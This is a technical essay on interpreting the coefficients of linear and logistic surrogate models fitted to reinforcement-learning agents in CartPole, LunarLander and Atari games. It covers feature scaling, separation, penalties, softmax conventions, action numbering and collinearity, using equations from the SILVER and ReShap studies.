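The 16 screen features in the Atari studies have no physical units, and their scale differs greatly between the two published versions of the work. In an MsPacman example from the October 2025 paper by Qian and colleagues, the linear surrogate for the PPO agent multiplies a feature value of 6,628.804 by a coefficient of 0.000277. In the 2026 ReShap paper, the corresponding equation has coefficients between about 0.06 and 0.9, and the non-zero features in the worked example lie between 4.40 and 12.54. The older coefficient is about 200 to 3,200 times smaller than the newer ones, but its term contributes 1.84 to f, which is within the range of the terms in the newer example (0.54 to 3.71).

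Both scales occur in the ReShap paper. Its decision tree for this agent uses feature thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08, while the questions for the human participants list values such as 15,111.683 for feature 12. Putting the three feature values from the first question into the paper's linear equation gives about −9,970, although the game's actions are numbered from 0 to 8. An error that large is obvious, but an error of a factor of two or three would be easy to overlook.

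The scale of such features is more arbitrary than the choice between metres and centimetres. If a network multiplies one of its internal features by 100 and the next layer divides the matching weights by 100, the agent behaves exactly as before, but a surrogate fitted to the features will have a coefficient for that feature a hundred times smaller. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning, so they also have no natural fixed step like "ten centimetres" or "one degree". The only practical scale is therefore each feature's spread over the visited states.

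The worked example shows that raw coefficient sizes can be misleading. The largest coefficients in the ReShap equation for the PPO agent are −0.892 for feature 12 and 0.764 for feature 1, but both features are zero in the example state, so they contribute nothing. Feature 13 has a coefficient of only 0.272, but its value is 12.54, so it adds 3.41. Feature 6 subtracts 3.71, and the total of 6.76 rounds to action 7.

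Qian and colleagues also had a language model write an explanation of this decision. The explanation ranks the features by these terms, with feature 13 as the main positive influence and feature 6 as the main negative one. This is better than ranking by coefficients, because changing a feature's unit doesn't change its term. But a term also depends on where the feature's zero is set. If feature 6 were close to 8.85 in every state the agent visits, its term would always be about −3.7 and would act as part of the constant. It would explain none of the differences between the agent's decisions, and its scaled coefficient would be close to zero. Checking this requires the spread of feature 6 over many states, which a single worked example can't supply.

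### When scaling does not restore the ranking

Shapley values can be compared across features with different units because they measure each feature's contribution in terms of the policy's output. For LunarLander, Qian and colleagues report that the craft's vertical velocity has the largest average Shapley value, ignoring signs, for all three agents. Altitude comes second for PPO and DQN.

In the PPO equation above, angular velocity has the largest raw coefficient, 4.57, compared with −2.69 for vertical velocity. Scaling the coefficients by each feature's standard deviation could plausibly resolve this disagreement. Vertical velocity would then have the larger coefficient if its standard deviation is more than 1.7 times that of angular velocity. In the paper's three example states for this agent, vertical velocity is between −0.58 and −0.17, while angular velocity never exceeds 0.05 in size.

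In the DQN equation, vertical velocity has the smallest coefficient in magnitude of all eight features, at −0.0293, and altitude has the largest, at −1.19. Vertical velocity would need a standard deviation 41 times that of altitude to rank first, which is implausible because the craft's altitude starts well above one unit and has to fall to about zero. The disagreement with the Shapley values must therefore have another source. The Shapley values describe the neural network, while the coefficients describe a linear surrogate that earned a far lower return. Scaling can correct for the features' units, but not for a surrogate that responds to different features from the agent.

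## Can coefficient sizes be compared between agents or between fits?

Multiplying every coefficient and the constant by the same positive number changes no decision. Doubling SILVER's CartPole equation for the DQN agent, for example, gives

f = −x − 1.374x′ − 2.18θ − 2θ′ − 0.036

Doubling all five numbers in the equation doubles f in every state without changing its sign, so the push is the same. A negative multiplier would swap the two actions. The boundary fixes only the four independent ratios among the five numbers. Their overall size depends on how the equation was fitted or printed.

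With ReShap's rounding, one has to subtract 0.5 from f before multiplying. Otherwise, doubling the equation would change f = 0.3 (push left) to f = 0.6 (push right).

In ReShap's CartPole equations, the coefficient of the pole's angle is 38.7 for the PPO agent and 3.97 for the DQN agent. The overall size of coefficients fitted by least squares has little to do with how strongly an agent responds, so this nearly tenfold difference doesn't show that the PPO agent responds ten times as strongly to a lean. The labels are 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the fitted values cannot vary more than the labels do. If the features vary little, the coefficients have to be large to cover the distance between 0 and 1.

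Suppose an agent pushes right whenever θ is positive and ignores everything else, and the recorded angles follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s. The fitted coefficient of θ is then about 0.4/s, so it is 4 if s is 0.1 radians and 40 if s is 0.01, although the policy is the same. The PPO agent may therefore have a larger coefficient partly because it held the pole steadier. This can't fully explain the difference between the agents, since the PPO agent's coefficient for the cart's position is smaller than the DQN agent's (0.892 against 1.48).

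### Where SILVER's −1 comes from

The −1 at the end of all six SILVER equations may come from a regression that predicts the last feature from the others. Li and colleagues may instead have fitted each equation another way and then divided it by the size of its last coefficient, which would be harmless. Their paper links to no code that would show which they did, so both explanations are inferences from the printed numbers.

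Predicting the last feature would also affect the ratios between coefficients. A regression minimises the squared errors in the feature it predicts, so predicting a different feature generally gives a different boundary. For example, given the four boundary points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), predicting the second feature from the first gives x₂ = 0.8x₁ + 0.3. Predicting the first from the second gives x₁ = 0.8x₂ + 0.3, or x₂ = 1.25x₁ − 0.375. The coefficient of x₁ is 0.8 times the size of the coefficient of x₂ in the first fit and 1.25 times in the second, so the predicted feature has the larger coefficient in both.

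With two features, the two ratios differ by a factor of r², where r is the correlation between the features across the boundary points (here r² is 0.64). If the points lie exactly on a line, r² is 1 and the choice makes no difference. The choice matters more as the points scatter, and with three or more features it can change whether two coefficients have the same sign. SILVER takes its boundary points from recorded states that are only approximately undecided, so some scatter is likely.

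If SILVER did predict θ′, its equations may overstate θ′ relative to the other features. Fitting the surrogate to the agent's actions avoids this problem because no feature is then used as the outcome.

### The log-odds reading

Logistic regression gives the overall size of f a meaning. For two actions, it models the probability of pushing right as

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ)

which is equivalent to log(p / (1 − p)) = f. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of pushing right, so f is the logarithm of the odds. Raising xᵢ by one unit with the other features fixed adds wᵢ to the log-odds and multiplies the odds by e to the power wᵢ. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles them.

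Doubling f now changes the action probabilities. The boundary stays at p = 0.5, but the probability at a state where f was 1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88. If an agent chooses at random with probabilities of this form, its coefficients have a definite size, and scaling them all up makes the switch between actions sharper. One could then compare two agents coefficient by coefficient, provided that the features have the same units.

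The surrogate's probabilities differ in meaning from the action probabilities that PPO and A2C networks output, because Qian and colleagues label each recorded state with the single action the policy chose and describe the recorded runs as deterministic. In one LunarLander state, the logistic surrogate for the PPO agent gives firing the left engine a probability of 0.38, the right engine 0.31 and the main engine 0.28. A deterministic agent fires the same engine every time it is in that state. The 0.38 reflects how poorly the surrogate's linear scores distinguish this state from others where the agent acts differently.

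### When a linear rule fits every label

Logistic regression chooses the coefficients that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If some linear rule predicts every action correctly, no finite coefficients fit best. For example, a record might contain two states, one with θ′ = −0.2 where the agent pushed left and one with θ′ = 0.2 where it pushed right. With f = wθ′, each recorded action has probability 0.55 at w = 1, 0.88 at w = 10 and almost exactly 1 at w = 100. Every increase in w improves the fit, so w grows without limit.

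Statisticians call this separation. Albert and Anderson (1984) proved in *On the Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates in Logistic Regression Models* that finite, unique estimates exist only if the groups overlap, meaning that no linear rule separates them, even when points are allowed to lie on the boundary.

Separation affects exactly the agents whose coefficients would be most worth reading. If an agent follows a linear rule and always takes the action it prescribes, any record of its behaviour that contains both actions is separated. An unpenalised logistic regression fitted to that record has no finite coefficient estimates, even though the agent's own rule has finite coefficients.

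Software still returns finite coefficients because it stops after a limited number of steps. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer, Nacson and colleagues, 2018) analyzes this for gradient descent, which improves the coefficients in many small steps. The size of the coefficients grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million about doubles it. Meanwhile, the ratios between the coefficients very slowly approach those of the boundary with the widest margin, which is the one whose nearest recorded state is as far away as possible. Only the few states closest to that boundary determine these limiting ratios.

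The two Atari studies suggest how much coefficient sizes can vary. In the October 2025 paper by Qian and colleagues, the logistic surrogate for the MsPacman PPO agent gives action 6 a score of 26.12 in one example state and the next-best action 16.12, so the odds in favor of action 6 over the other are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Yet this state is one of the 36 boundary points, where the agent is supposed to be undecided. In the ReShap example for the same game and algorithm, the two highest scores are 4.89 and 3.84, which gives odds of less than 3 to 1.

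Separation could plausibly explain the huge odds. Each action's score has 17 free parameters. A linear rule with that many can perfectly fit more than a third of all the ways to divide 36 points in general position between two actions. ReShap fits its surrogate to more than 76,000 states, where a perfect fit is much harder. But the example states and feature scales also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

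### Penalties and units

Analysts usually keep coefficients finite by adding a penalty, most often λ/2 times the sum of their squares, where they choose λ. In the example with two states, w is 1.7 for λ = 0.1, 7.4 for λ = 0.01 and 15.9 for λ = 0.001. The boundary is at θ′ = 0 each time, so the coefficients differ only because λ does.

Many analysts leave λ at their software's default. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, penalises squared coefficients in logistic regression unless the user changes the setting. The ReShap paper draws its decision trees in scikit-learn's default colours, so its logistic regressions may well come from the same library and include this penalty.

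A penalty on coefficient size also makes the boundary depend on the units of the features. If position is measured in centimetres instead of metres, a coefficient a hundred times smaller has the same effect, and a squared penalty on it is 10,000 times smaller. The fit therefore relies more on position.

An example with two features shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the agent pushes right at x = 0.1 metres and θ = 0.05 radians, and left at x = −0.1 and θ = −0.05. A fit with a squared penalty gives coefficients in proportion to the differences between the two states, 0.2 and 0.1, so the boundary is 2x + θ = 0. If x is measured in centimetres, the differences are 20 and 0.1, and the boundary is 200x + θ = 0. Converted back to metres, this is 20,000x + θ = 0, which depends almost entirely on position. If the cart is one millimetre left of centre and the pole leans right by 0.05 radians,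 the agent would push right under the first rule and left under the second.

The boundary with the widest margin also depends on the features' units, because its margin is a distance. Standardising the features before the fit removes this dependence, but the result then depends on the spread of the recorded states. Penalties also influence how a fit divides weight among correlated features, whatever the units.

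If the two Atari papers used the same penalty, it would hardly shrink the coefficients in the October 2025 paper, because the features there are so large that tiny coefficients are enough. It would shrink the coefficients in the ReShap paper more, so converting units would not fully account for the difference between the fits.

### Variation the surrogate leaves out

Even without separation or a penalty, the size of a logistic coefficient depends on causes that are missing from the model. Leaving out a cause that is unrelated to the included features generally pulls their coefficients towards zero, whereas in ordinary linear regression it doesn't bias them.

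Suppose the log-odds of pushing right are −1 + 2A + h, where A is a yes-or-no feature and h is a hidden cause that is −2 or 2 equally often, whatever the value of A. When A = 0, the probability of pushing right is 0.05 if h = −2 and 0.73 if h = 2, with an average of 0.39. When A = 1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.95, with an average of 0.61. A model without h can only fit the averages. Their log-odds are −0.45 and 0.45, so the coefficient of A is 0.90 instead of 2.

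*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) shows how this can mislead a comparison. In its data on promotions of biochemists, the number of published articles had a larger coefficient for men than for women. Publications may have helped men more, or unmeasured causes of promotion may have varied more among the women, which would shrink all their coefficients. *Logistic Regression* (Mood, 2010) extends the warning to comparisons between samples, points in time and models with different sets of variables. One alternative it discusses is the average change in probability. In the example above, A raises the probability of pushing right by 22 percentage points on average, whether or not the model includes h.

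A deterministic agent has no hidden causes of this kind if the surrogate receives every feature the network does. But the surrogate is linear and the network is not, and the part of the network's response that a linear sum can't express plays the same role. Suppose the agent pushes right whenever w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b + u is positive, where u stands for this nonlinear part. If u varies like a normal variable with standard deviation σ, independently of the features, the fitted logistic coefficients are roughly 1.7wᵢ/σ. (Independence is a strong assumption here, because u is itself computed from the features.)

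Two agents with the same linear response can therefore have very different coefficients. If u varies half as much in one of them, all its coefficients are twice as large. As σ approaches zero, the coefficients grow without limit, as they do under separation. For a deterministic agent, large logistic coefficients mainly indicate that a linear rule imitates the agent well in the recorded states. In this simple model, σ does not affect the ratios between coefficients because it divides every coefficient equally.

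### Comparing the CartPole equations

To compare the published CartPole equations, one can divide each by the size of its θ′ coefficient. The following ratios all count a push to the right as positive:

| Agent | Method | x | x′ | θ | θ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | SILVER | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1 |
| DQN | ReShap | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 1 |
| PPO | SILVER | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO | ReShap | 0.15 | 0.94 | 6.5 | 1 |
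| A2C | SILVER | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1 |
| A2C | ReShap | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1 |

For the PPO agents, the raw coefficients of θ have magnitudes of 1 and 38.7. Scale explains most of that gap, but a factor of 6.5 remains, and it affects decisions. If the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans right by 0.03 radians while swinging back at θ′ = −0.1, SILVER's equation pushes left because its θ′ term outweighs its θ term, whereas the θ term is larger in ReShap's equation, which pushes right.

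Qian and colleagues trained their own CartPole agents, so the gap between the two rows for PPO could come from the agents, the methods, or both. The angle has a larger ratio under ReShap for all three algorithms, as one would expect if SILVER predicted θ′ from the other features, but three pairs of separately trained agents are weak evidence that it did.

Ratios also depend on the feature chosen as the divisor. The ratio of position's coefficient to that of the pole's angular velocity is 0.50 in SILVER's DQN equation and 0.19 in its PPO equation. The DQN agent may respond more to position, or the PPO agent may respond more to angular velocity, but the ratios don't show which.

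The angle between two lists of coefficients avoids the choice of a divisor. For lists v and w it follows from

cos α = (v₁w₁ + … + vₙwₙ) / (|v| |w|)

where |v| is the square root of the sum of the squares in v. Multiplying either list by a positive number leaves α unchanged. An angle of zero means that all the ratios agree, and 180° means that the rules respond in exactly opposite ways.

The angle still depends on the units. For the two PPO equations it is 37° with the pole's angle and angular velocity in radians, but 12° with them in degrees. A sensible choice is to scale each feature by its standard deviation over the same set of states for both equations. In CartPole's starting states, all four features are independent and have the same spread, so one can use the printed coefficients directly. When the constants are small, two rules give different actions in a fraction of roughly α/180°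 of these states, so the two PPO equations would give different actions in about a fifth of them.

On this scale, the angle between the SILVER and ReShap equations is 13° for DQN and 16° for A2C. The angles among SILVER's three agents range from 8° to 15°, so for these two algorithms, changing both the method and the agent makes about as much difference as changing the agent alone. The exception is ReShap's PPO equation, which is 29° from both of the other ReShap equations. This suggests that something about that agent or its recorded states accounts for much of the gap between it and SILVER's PPO equation. Fitting both methods to the same agent would show how much the method contributes.

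Later in an episode the features have different spreads and become correlated, so the simple formula no longer corresponds to disagreement. One can then compute f from each equation in every state of a common record and correlate the two sets of values. This correlation doesn't depend on the units or on the overall size of either equation, but it does depend on the record, and two agents that balance the pole differently will produce different records.

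## What do the coefficients mean when there are more than two actions?

A single function f is enough for two actions. For tasks with more actions, such as LunarLander, which has four, researchers have fitted linear surrogates using either logistic regression, with a separate equation for each action, or linear regression, with one equation that predicts the action's number.

The logistic version computes a score for each action i, called its logit:

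fᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ

The softmax function then turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to one:

Pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

The surrogate chooses the action with the highest score. For the PPO agent in LunarLander, Qian and colleagues print these equations:

| Action | Constant | x | y | vₓ | v_y | θ | ω | c_L | c_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
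| 0, do nothing | 0.137 | 3.54 | 6.66 | −3.27 | 37.1 | −4.07 | −3.52 | 6.20 | 4.52 |
| 1, left engine | 0.318 | 11.5 | 5.51 | 18.3 | 14.7 | −41.9 | −32.9 | −0.354 | −2.54 |
| 2, main engine | −3.41 | −4.62 | −11.5 | 5.91 | −61.9 | 3.86 | −7.75 | −1.32 | −0.984 |
| 3, right engine | 2.95 | −10.4 | −0.643 | −20.9 | 10.1 | 42.1 | 44.2 | −4.53 | −0.994 |

The probability of each action depends on the coefficients of every action. Reading the last row as a list of what makes the surrogate fire the right engine is therefore misleading, as the textbook chapter *Multinomial Choices and Event Counts* warns.

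### Only differences between actions count

If we add the same number q to all four altitude coefficients, every score changes by qy, and every exponential in the softmax formula is multiplied by exp(qy). This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The same is true for the other features and the constants, so we can add the same list of numbers to every action's coefficients and constant without changing any probability. The data therefore determine only the differences between actions in these values.

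The coefficients have definite values only under a convention. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets the coefficients of one reference action to zero. Each remaining coefficient is then the change in the log-odds of its action against the reference when the feature rises by one unit. Another convention makes each feature's coefficients sum to zero across the actions. *Binned multinomial logistic regression for integrative cell type annotation* (2021) uses this condition and notes that its penalties enforce it automatically.

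When the fit penalises squared coefficients, each feature's coefficients always have a mean of zero across the actions. If the mean were not zero, subtracting it from all of them would make the sum of squares smaller without changing the probabilities.

The LunarLander coefficients follow this pattern. For altitude, 6.66 + 5.51 − 11.5 − 0.643 is 0.027, which is zero apart from rounding, and the other features give similar sums. This fits the earlier guess that the software applied a squared penalty by default but doesn't prove it, because gradient descent that starts with all coefficients at zero also keeps the sums at zero, with or without a penalty.

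The choice of convention can change both the sign and the size of a coefficient, as the altitude column shows:

| Convention | Do nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum to zero (as printed) | 6.66 | 5.51 | −11.5 | −0.643 |
| "Do nothing" as reference | 0 | −1.15 | −18.16 | −7.30 |
| Main engine as reference | 18.16 | 17.01 | 0 | 10.86 |

All three rows describe the same surrogate, but the altitude coefficient for the right engine is slightly negative, clearly negative or clearly positive depending on a choice unrelated to the agent.

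Comparing features within one action has the same problem. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017), a baseball study, points out that either of the two coefficients being compared can be increased by any amount without changing the fitted probabilities, as long as the other outcomes' coefficients for that feature increase by the same amount. In the right engine's row as printed, vertical velocity has only the fifth-largest coefficient. With the main engine as reference, its coefficient is 72.0, the largest of the eight. Scaling the features by their standard deviations would not remove this ambiguity, because it comes from the choice of reference, not the units.

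### The effect on a probability

The effect of a feature on an action's probability doesn't depend on the convention. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

log Pᵢ = fᵢ − log[exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

When xⱼ rises, the first term changes at the rate wᵢⱼ. The second changes at the rate P₁w₁ⱼ + … + P_Kw_Kⱼ, which is the average of the feature's coefficients over all actions, weighted by their current probabilities. Calling this average mⱼ, the probability itself changes at the rate

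∂Pᵢ/∂xⱼ = Pᵢ(wᵢⱼ − mⱼ)

An action therefore becomes more likely if its coefficient is above the weighted average, whether or not that coefficient is positive. Adding q to every coefficient also adds q to the average, so each coefficient's difference from the average stays the same.

If three equally likely actions have coefficients 0, 1 and 3 for some feature, the average coefficient is 4/3. The first action's probability changes at the rate ⅓(0 − 4/3) = −4/9, the second's at ⅓(1 − 4/3) = −1/9 and the third's at ⅓(3 − 4/3) = 5/9. These rates sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The second action has a positive coefficient, but its probability falls as the feature rises, because the third action's coefficient raises the average above 1. If we centre the coefficients so that they sum to zero, they become −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3, and the second action's coefficient is negative.

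Such reversals also occur in real data. Rodríguez works through a model of whether people are at school, at home or at work, with school as the reference. Being black has a positive coefficient for work, but a larger one, 0.813, for home. The predicted probability of working is therefore lower on average for black people (0.728) than for others (0.771), despite the positive coefficient. In an example about occupations in *Multinomial Choices and Event Counts*, all six estimated coefficients for sex are positive, between 4.06 and 6.24, but sex has a negative effect, −0.126, on the probability of the category with the smallest coefficient.

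Centring gives the correct signs in the three-action example only because the actions are equally likely. In general, the average has to be weighted by the action probabilities in the given state. The LunarLander state mentioned earlier, at altitude 0.63, has probabilities of 0.03, 0.38, 0.28 and 0.31 for actions 0 to 3, so the weighted average of the altitude coefficients is about −1.13. The right engine's centred coefficient is −0.643, which is above this average, so the probability of firing the right engine rises with altitude, at a rate of about 0.15 per unit, even though the coefficient is negative.

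This rise soon ends, because increasing altitude moves probability towards the actions with larger coefficients, which raises the weighted average. After about 0.01 units, the average passes the right engine's coefficient of −0.643, and that engine's probability starts to fall. With the other features fixed, the probability is 0.23 at an altitude of 0.53, 0.31 at 0.63 and 0.27 at 0.73. These figures come from calculations using the printed equations. In a softmax model, only the actions with the largest and smallest coefficients for a feature have probabilities that always move in one direction as it increases. An action in between becomes more likely up to some point and less likely after it, though that point may lie outside the feature's actual range.

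### Reading one pair of actions at a time

For a surrogate that always takes the action with the highest score, probabilities matter less than the points where one action replaces another. Actions i and k have equal scores where

fᵢ − fₖ = (wᵢ₁ − wₖ₁)x₁ + … + (wᵢₙ − wₖₙ)xₙ + (bᵢ − bₖ) = 0

This is an ordinary linear boundary, and its coefficients are differences, so they don't depend on the convention. The left-hand side is also the log-odds of i against k. A positive coefficient means raising the feature increases the odds of i against k, whatever happens to the other actions. *Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) recommends the form with a reference class partly because each list of coefficients then describes a contrast between two classes.

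For the main engine against doing nothing in LunarLander, subtracting the two rows gives

f₂ − f₀ = −3.55 − 8.16x − 18.16y + 9.18vₓ − 99.0v_y + 7.93θ − 4.23ω − 7.52c_L − 5.50c_R

This equation makes physical sense. Falling faster makes v_y more negative and favours the main engine, while height and leg contact favour doing nothing. With the other features at zero, the main engine has the higher score when v_y is below −0.036 − 0.183y. The surrogate appears to fire the main engine when the descent speed exceeds about 0.22 at an altitude of 1, but only 0.04 near the ground.

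However, the surrogate never switches between these two actions when the other features are zero. At every altitude, one of the side engines scores higher than both actions at the point where they tie. At an altitude of 1, for example, doing nothing and the main engine both score about −1.3, while the left engine scores 2.6. The boundary between two actions affects the choice only where both score higher than all the others. This happens with both legs on the ground at y = 0, where doing nothing and the main engine both score about 4.7 at v_y = −0.167, far higher than the side engines. A faster descent then switches the choice from doing nothing to the main engine.

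Four actions form six pairs, so a reader can still examine every boundary. RoadRunner has 153 pairs, each with 16 coefficients, so a reader would have to start from the action chosen in a particular state and compare it with the runner-up.

### Regression on the action's number

Linear regression avoids these extra equations by treating the action's number as a quantity. The algorithm in Qian and colleagues' October 2025 paper lists a separate boundary fᵢⱼ for each pair of actions as its output. But its fitting step uses the whole table of boundary states each time, and the paper gives one linear equation per agent.

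The 2025 paper rounds the prediction down, so 6.37 becomes action 6, whereas ReShap rounds to the nearest integer. Rounding down works poorly with least squares because the fitted values fall both above and below the labels. If the agent always takes action 7 in some part of the game and the surrogate predicts 6.9 there, rounding down gives action 6.

The following table sets ReShap's linear equation for the LunarLander PPO agent, already printed above, beside those for the other two agents:

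| Agent | Constant | x | y | vₓ | v_y | θ | ω | c_L | c_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.81 | −0.0252 | −0.575 | −0.676 | −2.69 | 1.12 | 4.57 | −0.536 | −1.12 |
| A2C | 1.28 | 0.0504 | 0.0434 | −0.912 | −3.29 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 0.163 | −0.671 |
| DQN | 2.18 | −0.0538 | −1.19 | −0.938 | −0.0293 | −0.0808 | −0.178 | −0.957 | −0.247 |

Qian and colleagues work through a state for the PPO agent with x = −0.155, y = 0.455, vₓ = 0.021, v_y = −0.170, θ = −0.032, ω = 0.013 and no leg contact. Substituting these values gives

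f = 1.81 + 0.004 − 0.262 − 0.014 + 0.457 − 0.036 + 0.059 ≈ 2.02

which rounds to 2, the main engine. They take the large positive term for vertical velocity as confirmation that the descent speed drives the choice to fire the main engine. But without that term f would be 1.56, which also rounds to 2.

The velocity coefficient also, oddly, makes the equation switch from the main engine to the right engine when the craft in this state falls faster than about 0.35, because the prediction then rises above 2.5. The equation predicts "do nothing" only if the craft is rising at more than 0.39. The negative coefficient means that falling faster favours a higher action number, and the right engine happens to have the highest number. In the logistic surrogate, falling faster favours the main engine over every other action, because the main engine's velocity coefficient is the lowest of the four.

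The numbering also places the main engine (2) between the left engine (1) and the right engine (3). When the agent sometimes fires the left engine and sometimes the right in states that a linear equation can barely separate, the average label is near 2, so the regression predicts the main engine. Something similar happens in the state at altitude 0.63. Among the three engines, the logistic surrogate gives the left the highest probability and the main the lowest, but its probability-weighted average action number is 1.9. The linear equation gives 1.92 for this state and fires the main engine.

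In MsPacman, the average action number can fall on an action that the agent never uses. The PPO agent's record contains only actions 0, 6, 7 and 8. In ReShap's example for the logistic surrogate, the probabilities are 0.23 for action 0, 0.65 for action 6 and 0.13 for action 8. The average is 4.9, which rounds to action 5.

### Renumbering the actions

The signs of the coefficients depend on how the actions are numbered. If we keep only the states in which the LunarLander agent fires an engine, the labels are 1, 2 and 3. Swapping the labels of the left and right engines changes every label a to 4 − a. If the best linear fit to the old labels was f, the best fit to the new ones is 4 − f. The constant b therefore becomes 4 − b, and every coefficient changes sign, even though the agent, the recorded states and the engine fired in each state are the same.

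This swap is harmless to a reader who knows the numbering, because the surrogate still chooses the same actions. If we instead swap the labels of the main and right engines, the right engine's label falls between the other two, and the regression generally produces a different surrogate.

The algebra of least squares explains both cases. For each action i, one could fit a separate regression to a label that is 1 when the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. If uᵢⱼ is the coefficient of feature j in that regression, the coefficient in the regression on action numbers is

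wⱼ = 0·u₀ⱼ + 1·u₁ⱼ + 2·u₂ⱼ + 3·u₃ⱼ

Each action's number is its weight. With all four actions included, swapping 1 and 3 turns wⱼ into 4(u₁ⱼ + u₂ⱼ + u₃ⱼ) − wⱼ. The sum in brackets describes how the feature affects whether any engine fires. If the sum is zero, the coefficient only changes sign. Otherwise, its size can change too, and its sign may or may not change.

A feature can also have a coefficient of zero even though it affects the choice of action. Suppose that one more unit of a feature raises the predicted share of main-engine firings by 0.2 and lowers the shares of the left and right engines by 0.1 each. Its coefficient is then −0.1 + 2(0.2) − 3(0.1) = 0. If the main engine were number 3 and the right engine number 2, the coefficient would be 0.3.

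Cancellation of this kind may have affected the DQN equation. Its three smallest coefficients in magnitude are those for vertical velocity, horizontal position and the craft's angle. In the logistic surrogate for the same agent, these three features have the widest coefficient ranges across the four actions (8.97, 6.45 and 10.11, respectively). The two surrogates use the same units, so units can't explain the mismatch. The near-zero velocity coefficient, which conflicts with the Shapley ranking, may therefore be partly due to the numbers assigned to the actions. The printed equations aren't enough to separate this effect from other differences between the two fits, such as how each handles correlated features.

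Qian and colleagues themselves caution that regressing action numbers on a single continuous output is "ill-posed". They observe that the equation can recover the action in individual examples even when the return over a whole episode collapses. For RoadRunner's 18 actions, they say the approach "simply does not work".

### Two actions and ordered actions

Two actions are an exception because no third action can lie between them. If the actions are numbered c and d, with c ≠ d, each action's number is c + (d − c)t, where t is 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. Changing the numbers therefore rescales the coefficients, or reverses all their signs as in CartPole, but the threshold changes to match and the boundary stays the same.

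With only two actions, 0 and 1, the softmax formula also simplifies. The probability of action 1 changes with feature j at the rate P₀P₁(w₁ⱼ − w₀ⱼ), so the sign of the difference w₁ⱼ − w₀ⱼ gives the direction of the effect in every state. Ordinary two-action logistic regression reports this difference as its coefficient. Software that reports two centred lists of coefficients gives half the difference in each list, with opposite signs.

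Action numbers can also make sense when the actions have a natural order. *Multinomial Choices and Event Counts* uses different models for ordered outcomes, such as bond ratings, and unordered ones, such as the choice between a train and a car. MountainCar's standard actions run from accelerating left through no acceleration to accelerating right, so a prediction halfway between the extremes means no acceleration. A linear regression on the action numbers still assumes that the two steps are equally large. Ordered logistic regression drops this assumption by estimating the thresholds between neighbouring actions from the data.

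## What happens to fitted coefficients when the inputs are correlated?

Suppose an engineer mounts two angle sensors on the pole in CartPole and gives both readings, x₁ and x₂, to the agent. If the readings are equal in every recorded state, a surrogate with weights (1, 0) computes f = x₁. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and weights of (5, −4) give 5x₁ − 4x₂, and both of these also equal x₁. All three surrogates choose the same action in every recorded state, so they have the same fidelity. They differ only when one reading moves without the other, for instance because a sensor slips:

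| Weights | Change in f if x₁ alone rises by 0.1 | Change in f if x₂ alone rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (5, −4) | 0.5 | −0.4 |

This response to a single feature is what a coefficient is supposed to describe, and the record contains no example of it.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes the same problem for a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations. A person shows the arm how to pick up a coffee cup, and a bowl always stands next to the cup. If W* is the person's true list of weights, the arm can learn W* + V instead, where V is any list of weights that gives zero in every demonstration. The arm then copies the demonstrations perfectly but goes wrong once somebody moves the bowl. In the sensor example, if the true weights are (1, 0), V is (4, −4) for the surrogate with weights (5, −4). Such a V exists only if one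 input is an exact linear function of the others, so the paper's claim that any non-zero correlation between the inputs creates one is too strong.

Real sensors never agree exactly, so one set of weights fits best, but the data can contain little evidence for it. Suppose x₂ = x₁ + d, where x₁ and d are independent and normally distributed around zero, and the standard deviation of d is a hundredth that of x₁. Weights of (5, −4) then give f = x₁ − 4d, which differs in sign from x₁ in about 1.3 per cent of states. In a record of 1,000 states, about 13 distinguish this surrogate from the one with weights (1, 0).

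### How correlation inflates the error

Statisticians call strong linear dependence among features collinearity, and they can calculate how much uncertainty it adds. For least squares, Dai and colleagues give the standard result that the estimated coefficients vary around the true ones with covariance σ²(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹. Here σ² is the variance of the errors, and Φ is the table of features with one row for each example. For a single coefficient in an equation with a constant, this becomes

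Var(wⱼ) = σ² / (N sⱼ²) × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

where N is the number of states and sⱼ is the standard deviation of xⱼ. Rⱼ² is the share of the variance of xⱼ that a linear regression on the other features accounts for. The factor 1/(1 − Rⱼ²) is the variance inflation factor. It arises because only the part of xⱼ that the other features don't predict provides information about wⱼ.

With two features, R² is the square of their correlation r. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3, and its standard error by 2.3. A correlation of 0.99 multiplies the variance by 50 and the standard error by 7.1. Offsetting that increase would take 50 times as many states.

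Most of the uncertainty is in how the weight is divided between the correlated features. For two features with equal spread and a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the sum w₁ + w₂ is about 0.7 times what it would be without correlation, while the standard error of the difference w₁ − w₂ is 10 times as large. We can therefore estimate quite precisely how f changes when both features rise together. If one coefficient is estimated too high, the other is usually estimated too low by a similar amount.

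Checking correlations pair by pair can miss collinearity. Suppose four features are independent with equal spread, and a fifth is their sum. The fifth has a correlation of only 0.5 with each of the others, but together they predict it exactly, so its variance inflation factor is infinite.

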